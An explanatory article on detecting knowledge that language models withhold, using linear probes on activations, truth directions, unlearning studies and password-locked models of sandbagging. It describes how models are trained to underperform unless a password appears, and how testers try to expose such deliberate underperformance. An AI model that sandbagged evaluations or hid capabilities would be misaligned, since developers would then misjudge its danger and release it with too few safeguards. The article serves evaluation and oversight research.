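# Reading a Language Model's Knowledge from Its Internal States When It Will Not State It

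## What is withheld knowledge, and why can outputs alone not reveal it?

Withheld knowledge is knowledge that a language model can use under one condition but does not state under another. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Testers mostly judge a model by its output, but some researchers try to read answers from the numbers the model computes while producing it. Their work overlaps with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed in 2021. Its example was an AI that guards a diamond and could report a theft its cameras miss.

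### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose a test asks a model when the World Health Organization was founded and offers four options: (A) 1919, (B) 1945, (C) 1948 and (D) 1949. The right answer is C, but the model answers D. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the founding year, 1948 rather than 1949, as an example of a fact that nobody can guess from general knowledge. So either the model learned the year in training or it has no good way to tell C from D.

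The model may be withholding the answer because something in its training or instructions leads it to answer wrongly in this context, though it answers correctly in others. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, produced this behaviour in eight models by instructing them to answer contrary to what they knew.

A model may also have the answer but fail to produce it, much as a person can have a name on the tip of the tongue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and let them complete it. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The first token gives away part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. But a random first token made every model worse, and the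 models also answered most of the corrected questions successfully when they reasoned first.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could supply a fact inside the Wikipedia passage it came from, then asked about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts in context, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first.

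A third possibility is that the model never had the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to guaranteeing this for hazardous biology. They filtered text about it out of the training data and trained models from scratch on what was left.

A model may also fail to answer because someone removed the knowledge. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model that already has it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled 4,157 four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Unlearning cut one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

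However, unlearning often fails to fully remove information from a model. Deeb and Roger took models after unlearning, retrained them on some of the supposedly deleted facts, and tested them on others, choosing facts so that learning some would not help with the rest. The models recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on the facts they had not been retaught, so most of the information was still in them after unlearning. A developer may therefore believe that a fact is gone when the model still has it.

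In all four cases the tester sees the letter D. A longer test does not by itself tell the cases apart. A model that knows nothing about a subject scores about 25% on four-option questions, and so does a model that knows every answer but picks its letters at random. A model that keeps getting unguessable questions right must have had the answers, but a model that gets them wrong might have got them right with a prompt the tester did not find. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about capabilities in general.

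A score well below chance is strong evidence that a model knows the answers, because it has to identify the right ones to avoid them. Psychologists use this test to catch people who fake an impairment. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried it on three small models, telling them to underperform on purpose on ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. None scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. Llama-3-8B, whose behaviour changed most, answered E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct, and its accuracy on physics questions where E was correct rose by 33 points. The other two models were able to avoid right answers when asked for the least likely option, with scores as low as 2.4%, but did not do so when told to underperform. A tester therefore cannot count on getting a below-chance score from a model that is underperforming on purpose.

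### From tokens to a letter

Knowing how a model produces its output helps show what the output leaves out. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is fairly small by current standards.

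Each layer does two things at every token position. An attention step brings in information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward step then works on that position alone. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

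where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. This running vector is the *residual stream*: every layer reads from it and adds to it. The numbers that the model computes at each layer and each token are its *activations*.

Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The weights store whatever the model has learned from its training data, while the activations show only what the model computes from the current text using those weights.

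The model converts the final vector at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks the most likely token or, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, samples one according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

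Suppose the letters A to D get scores of 1.0, 0.5, 3.0 and 3.2 (invented numbers), and ignore all other tokens. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 6%, 3%, 41% and 50%. If the program picks the most likely token, it prints D, and someone who sees only the D can't tell that C was a close second. For a question of 60 tokens, the 32-layer model computes 60 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or nearly eight million, in the residual stream alone, but the output is one of four letters, which is two bits of information.

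### What a tester can see

*Black-box* methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods also use its activations or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places partial access, such as access to token probabilities, in a grey area between the two. Outside testers seldom get much more than black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as often limited to sending queries, subject to the developer's discretion, and rarely starting more than a few weeks before launch.

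Black-box testers have several ways to look for withheld knowledge. They can reword the question, add worked examples or let the model reason for longer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that reading it can help to tell apparent underperformance from a real limit. These are all forms of *elicitation*, which is any technique meant to make a model show what it knows or can do. Elicitation also includes more intrusive techniques, such as further training.

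*Sandbagging* means underperforming on an evaluation while keeping the capability that the evaluation measures. This definition compares performance with the model's true capability, but *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the true capability might be unknown. A tester who suspects sandbagging needs to know how well the model could have done, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

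### Models with a known secret

Researchers avoid this circularity by deliberately giving a model an unwanted behaviour, so that they already know the truth when they study it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, a term from biology. For sandbagging, the usual choice is the *password-locked model*, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced.

Researchers can train a capable model to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. They collect a much weaker model's answers to ordinary prompts, along with strong answers to similar prompts that include the password, and train the capable model to reproduce both sets. For programming problems, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, to imitate a smaller one with 1 billion whenever the password was missing. The resulting model writes good code when given the password and poor code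 otherwise.

The password contains no information about the task, so if the same weights do well with it and badly without it, the capability was in the model both times. An ordinary evaluation lacks this ground truth. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set formal requirements for their model organisms' passwords. A password had to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions, and the password could not hint at how to solve them.

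Password-locked models follow a rule that researchers trained into them, so they are only stand-ins for models that sandbag because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do on the spot. Taylor and colleagues warn that the password-locked models may be easier to unlock.

### What "know" means here

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no settled definition of knowledge for language models, and offers a formal one. Here, to *know* something means to have an ability under a stated condition. For example, a password-locked model may know the founding year of the World Health Organization in the sense that it gives the right year when the password is present. This does not require the model to be conscious or to intend anything. "Hiding" is likewise shorthand for answering correctly under one condition and wrongly under another.

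The strictness of the condition makes a large difference. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as *encoded* if the model usually gets it right in at least one of two tasks that include the original passage. They count it as *known* only if the model usually gets it right in all four of their questions without the passage. Two of those questions reverse the fact, for example by asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. To measure how well a detector spots hiding, Dingeto requires the model to answer correctly under every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that always picks C can never pass, and a model that guesses at random each time passes on about one question in 256.

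Some of the disagreement about unlearning comes from different definitions of when knowledge is erased. Dingeto treats knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. Deeb and Roger treat it as erased only if the weights retain no trace of which answer was right, so a model can pass Dingeto's test and fail theirs.

### Why it matters whether the model tried

AI developers use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs. Li and colleagues, for instance, take a low score on their benchmark to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. As Dingeto states explicitly, that inference assumes the model was trying to answer. If it was not, the developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

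A model can withhold knowledge without scheming. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer could cause this by accident, through unlearning that only suppresses a capability, or through training that stops a model from refusing openly but leaves it underperforming quietly instead. A developer could also do it on purpose, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

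The right response depends on which of the four explanations is true. If the model merely failed to recall the answer, a better prompt may be enough to raise its score. If it never had the knowledge, bringing the capability out takes far more work: the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards typically gave way within several hundred steps. (Even the filtered models could use such information once someone put it in the prompt.)

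### The case for looking inside

The intuition behind reading internal states is that a model must represent a fact somewhere to use it. To deliberately avoid the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a model first has to identify it, and that work should leave traces in the activations even when the letter it outputs shows none.

A model that withholds an answer may not represent it internally. Llama-3-8B did not need to find the right answer to say E. If a model stops working on a question early enough, it may never compute the answer, and its activations will not contain it. Knowledge can also be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations on a given prompt. Deeb and Roger note that *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on activations, do poorly on some unlearned models from which a well-made prompt can still extract the information. When Dingeto's method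 finds nothing, the result does not show whether someone erased the answer or the model never had it. Whether a model still represents an answer it withholds therefore has to be tested case by case, as in later sections.

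## How is an answer read from a model's activations?

The usual way to find out whether a model represents an answer is to train a probe on its activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" for classifiers they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared a probe to a thermometer because it takes a reading at one spot without changing the model.

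Each layer of such a network computes only from what came before it, so a later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than an earlier one. But in a network called ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the later layers held the information in a form that a simple classifier could use. Most probes are deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself, while a linear one depends far more on what the model has already worked out.

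### Training a probe

A researcher first needs examples with known answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, could not find a suitable set, so they built one of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the sentences from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then took a number from another row to write the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

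The false examples need to be chosen as carefully as the true ones. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first compared multiple-choice science questions followed by the correct answer with the same questions followed by nothing. In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, the probe built this way picked the right option only 27.6% of the time. They attribute this to the probe mostly detecting the presence of an answer, right or wrong. When they compared correct answers with incorrect ones instead, accuracy rose to 66.5%. Picking the option to which the model gave the highest probability was 44.4% accurate.

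Next, the researcher runs the model on each example and saves the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. For a question, the input is the question followed by a candidate answer. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each example becomes a list of 4,096 numbers labeled true or false.

A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results. If $h$ is the vector and $w$ the list of weights, the score is $w \cdot h$, and the probe classifies an example as true when its score passes a threshold. Since $w$ has as many entries as $h$, it is also a direction in the space of activations. When the labels are true and false, researchers call this direction a *truth direction*.

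There are two standard ways to find $w$. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $b$ is a constant that sets the threshold. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a total penalty, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write as

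$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and $y_i$ is +1 for a true example and −1 for a false one. The first term grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second term penalizes large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$.

The other method, difference of means, needs no search. It averages the vectors of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

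$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for this method, which they call mass-mean probing, in *The Geometry of Truth*. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

The last step is to test the probe on examples it was not trained on. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few thousand examples, so a high score on the training examples means very little. For multiple-choice questions, whole questions should be held out of training. Dingeto retracted a claim after a probe that had scored 0.68 on questions from its training set scored only 0.37 on new ones.

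A held-out test can also check whether a probe depends on what the model has learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. Linear probes scored 71–83% on questions about facts in that data, but only 51–64% on questions about events after the data ended. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers had dropped every question about later events that any of the models ever answered correctly.

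### A worked example

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements have the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (0, 1).

The average of the true statements is (2.5, 1.5) and the average of the false ones is (0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, 0), so the probe's score is twice the first number, and the second has no effect. The threshold is the score of the midpoint between the averages, (1.5, 1.5), which is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 3. A new statement at (2.2, 0) scores 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true.

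Logistic regression with no penalty on the weights would give the same dividing line here, but the two methods can give different results. If the false statement at (0, 1) were at (0, −3) instead, the false average would be (0.5, −0.5), the direction (2, 2) and the threshold 4. The other false statement, at (1, 2), would then score 6 and wrongly count as true. Logistic regression would keep the same line and classify all four statements correctly, because its line depends mostly on the examples closest to it.

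Marks and Tegmark describe a case that favours difference of means. If the activations also encode another property of the statements, in a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression changes its own direction to reduce interference from that property. It still classifies well, but its direction no longer points from false to true. They tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then called them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones. Using statements about cities to find the directions, difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they scored 0.58 and 0.55.

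Logistic regression and the difference of means classify about equally well. Armstrong and colleagues found them within 2.1 percentage points of each other whenever both were trained on the same 50 examples.

### Accuracy and AUC

Suppose a probe with a threshold of 3 gives three true statements scores of 6, 5 and 2, and three false ones scores of 4, 1 and 0. It gets four of the six right, so its accuracy is 67%.

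AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one here, and the true one scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 2 against 4), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but gives the false statements the higher scores.

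If a change of wording adds 4 to every score, the ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.89, but all six statements pass the threshold and accuracy falls to 50%. A high AUC is good evidence that the activations separate true from false, but judging a single statement also requires a well-placed threshold.

### Which token, which layer, how many labels

A vector from the middle of a statement cannot reflect how the statement ends, because attention uses only the text up to that point. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. They then pasted these, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and recorded how far the model's verdict moved toward "true". The positions that mattered were the city's name, the last word of the claim, the full stop after it, and the place where the model gave its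 verdict. They chose the full stop for their probes because vectors at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

Dingeto's probe scores each answer option separately. Its accuracy was 0.85 at the option's last token, 0.79 with an average over all the option's tokens, and 0.53 at the first token. For chat models, an even later token may work better. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a standard truth probe on models playing characters that contradict the facts. The probe did little better than chance at the end of the statement, but markedly better at the token that closes the model's turn.

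The best layer is usually somewhat past the middle. In a 32-layer model, Azaria and Mitchell got 65% accuracy at layer 16, 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. Dingeto's best was layer 24 of 43, with almost nothing to read in the early layers or the last ones, and Armstrong and colleagues put the best layer at 56–70% of the way through all five of their models. Azaria and Mitchell had expected something like this, on the grounds that early layers deal with low-level features of the text and the last layer is busy with the next token. (The logit lens, a tool that converts the vectors of intermediate layers straight into tokens, comes up later.)

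Picking a layer only because a probe scores well there is risky. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probe was almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUC was close to 0 on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Those early probes may have detected only whether the city and country go together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". The problem was gone by the middle layers. Probes for whether sums were correct began to work only in later layers.

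A probe may need few labels. Dingeto's probe reached 0.82 with ten training questions and did no better with 160. Armstrong and colleagues saw no gain from doubling their 50 examples to 100, and some methods use no labels. However, these results are for test questions of the same kind as the training questions, and adding more training questions of that kind does not prepare a probe for other kinds.

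Some models have a few activation dimensions with enormous values, which can distort a difference of means. Suppose the statements in the worked example had a third number that stays near 1,000 and is unrelated to truth. By chance, it might average 1,010 for the true statements and 1,000 for the false ones, making the direction (2, 0, 10). If a new statement's third number is 20 higher than usual, its score rises by 200, while the real difference between the average true and false statement adds only 4. Standardising fixes this by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary on the same scale. For Gemma-3, this raised Dingeto's accuracy from 0.389 to 0.735.

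### How far a truth direction carries

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five of their topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% or 83%, depending on the language model. Asking one of these models directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. But according to Azizian and colleagues, adding negations reduced these probes' accuracy by roughly 20% when two other researchers, Levinstein and Herrmann, repeated the experiment.

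Marks and Tegmark got much better transfer with linear probes. Probes they trained only on statements like "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean, in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They also checked that the probes were not just tracking how probable the text was. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false, so a probe that tracked probability would fail on sentences like this.

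For comparison, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests a classifier that uses only a statement's words, not a model's activations. It scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish words, while Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes had scored 96% and 99%. But a difference-of-means probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the larger one. It had presumably learned that the bigger number comes first in a true statement. Training on both kinds of statement prevents this, so Marks and Tegmark recommend adding opposites.

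Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly found tighter limits. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether the model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement someone else wrote was true. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and questions about biology or mathematics. Training on six sets did not solve the problem when the probes were tested on the seventh.

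The directions themselves also differ, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In two of the models Armstrong and colleagues studied, the cosine between any two of the directions for school science, high-school biology and common misconceptions was within 0.15 of zero. This doesn't establish that models have no general representation of truth, though it may suggest it.

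Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this does not follow. Activations in their data varied mostly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ along the rest with little effect on their scores. When they weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the resulting measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their probes also transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

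The same probes were nearly useless on sycophantic answers, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUC about 0.55). But a single probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. This is compatible with what Azizian and colleagues found, since their training data left out the kind of question they were testing on. A general direction may well exist, but so far researchers have needed examples of each kind of case to find it. That is a problem for a tester who suspects a model of withholding answers in a way nobody has seen before.

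Probes also transfer less well to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on true and false statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUC of 0.82, so the answer was at least partly readable. A probe trained on two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones. For sums with two or three operations, the activations for right and wrong answers were largely intermixed. The researchers did not check whether the models could do these sums, so there may have been no answer to read.

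Dingeto reports the best transfer. A probe fitted on one of three multiple-choice tests lost at most 0.05 in accuracy on another. All three tests have the same format, and the probe compares the options within a question, which may cancel much of the difference between topics.

### New phrasings

Results on rewording are just as mixed, and depend heavily on how thorough the rewording is. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A direction with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, even when the paraphrase only swapped in synonyms. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a far smaller drop, to 0.926, on questions the probe had not seen. Its test was much easier because its paraphrases only put a phrase such as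 "To be precise" in front of the answer.

Truth directions also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones they had found without it. Probes trained on sums with two operations had done poorly on simple facts without the question, but with it they reached an average AUC of 0.96.

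Training probes on more varied text can fix some of these failures. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Kumar found that a change of style alone made probes on a 27-billion-parameter model perform no better than chance, and that training on several styles restored near-perfect detection. The model still represented the answer, but the original probes used the wrong direction in the activations.

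Sometimes the model's representation is at fault. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on each altered version of the text so that the probes could adapt to it. The AUC was at least 0.96 on unaltered true and false statements, but it fell when they added typos, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. It fell fastest for the largest model they compared, which has 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that typos and Yoda's grammar are not typical of an evaluation. The translations, however, were ordinary text.

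Negation did not reduce the probe's accuracy in their main test once the probe had been trained on negated sentences. So the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found probably came from the probe. Retraining a probe on the new kind of text is a simple way to tell whether the probe or the model caused a failed reading.

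## Do models with no reason to hide anything know more than they say?

A probe can find correct answers that a model's output misses, even when nobody has trained or told the model to hide anything. How often this happens depends on what counts as output: the answer itself, the probabilities behind it, or the model's response when asked to check an answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared all three with a probe, using the same definition of knowledge throughout.

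### Knowledge as ranking

One answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it can change with the wording of the question or the luck of sampling. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question and score each one. Their measure of knowledge works like an AUC for a single question. It is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

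$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $S$ is the scoring method, $q$ is the question, and the bracket equals 1 when the right answer $a$ scores higher than the wrong answer $\tilde a$. If $K$ is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to that method.

An *external* scoring method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an *internal* one may also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance. Nobody can test every external method, so a better prompt could always overturn a finding of hidden knowledge.

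Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods. The first uses the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of a "correct" verdict. Their internal method is a linear probe.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

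| Answer | Right? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Asked to check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
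| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so $K$ is 3/8. Asking the model to check the answers raises this to 5/8 ("Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and ties do not count). The probe gets all eight pairs right, but it gives its top answer a probability of only 0.465, so accepting only answers above 0.5 would have ruled out all six.

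### A thousand tries per question

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B roughly 1,700 questions each, about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's greedy answer, which comes from picking the most probable token at every step, and sampled 1,000 more answers. If the dataset's own answer was not among these, as was the case for 64% of questions, they added it. Another language model marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%.

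The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one, which they got from the same model by making its sampling more random. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right.

The probe had the highest $K$ for every model and every kind of question. On average it beat the best external method by 40% in relative terms (for example, 0.7 against 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external method was always asking the model to check an answer, and Llama's gap was small because this method worked well on it. The probe's lead over the other two methods was considerably larger. So much of what Llama failed to produce could be detected without the probe, by showing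 Llama the answer and reading the probability of its verdict.

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. The figure was 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

The probe might have ranked the added answer highly because it was the only candidate the model did not write. Probability can't explain the ranking, since the right answers in the probe's training set were the model's own greedy answers, and a probe that favoured probable answers would have ranked the added one low. Style is harder to rule out, because every right answer in the training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the probe may have partly learned how the dataset writes names.

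Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe improved accuracy over the greedy answer by 12% in relative terms, but by only 2.5 percentage points. Gemma gained the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%, despite having the largest gap in $K$. A further relative gain of about 40% is unattainable because the model never samples the answers that the probe would pick. The probe also missed many right answers that the models did sample, though some may have been lucky guesses.

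Orgad, Toker and colleagues had already tried this with 30 samples per question in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). On trivia questions, their probe hardly improved Mistral 7B's accuracy where the model was usually right. It added as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups of questions where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, split its answers between a right one and a wrong one, or gave many different answers.

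Part of the probe's success came from reading activations at the right token. In a long reply about the capital of Connecticut, for example, it read them at "Hartford" instead of at the end. Choosing the token this way raised the probe's AUC for telling right trivia answers from wrong ones from 0.71 to 0.85, while the best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75. But probes trained on one kind of task rarely beat the output probabilities on another. The exceptions were mostly tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

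### Innocent reasons for disagreement

By 2023, some researchers were comparing disagreements between a model's answers and probes on its activations to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked whether the comparison held for two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe on its activations rates "no" as more likely.

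They sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model's output were. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong, and say that even this does not establish intent. Such cases were common in only one of their three datasets, where the probe also made many errors.

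Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: answers that a probe gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time, while the models were often overconfident. The models' output also contained information that the probes lacked, since a weighted average of the two, with weights tuned on separate questions, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the output, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the combination.

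Newer models can show the same pattern. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares probes with the confidence that models state in their forecasts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, once the comparison excluded reasoning that gave the answer away, the probe's AUC was 0.055 higher, but the confidence interval included zero. The probe's advantage was mainly in calibration. For a related model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at ranking.

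A model can appear to know much less than it does if its threshold for answering YES is misplaced. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, so the model appears to have knowledge that its answers don't show.

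But the model's own scores for YES and NO contained most of the same information. YES always scored higher, but the gap was smaller when the conclusion was invalid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold on this gap, which requires choosing one number and no access to activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of these scores.

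This is the most serious challenge to claims of hidden knowledge, but it does not account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues. They compared rankings based on the model's internal states with rankings based on its outputs, and moving a threshold does not change a ranking. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues asked for facts that the model had to recall. A model may well state a conclusion it has just worked out more reliably than an obscure fact from its training, such as whom someone married.

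A model can also work out the answer and attach it to the wrong label. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03. Someone could easily mistake this for deliberate avoidance of right answers.

Probes also have an unfair advantage because they learn from labelled examples of the task, while the model usually gets only a prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the same kind of examples, the model scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

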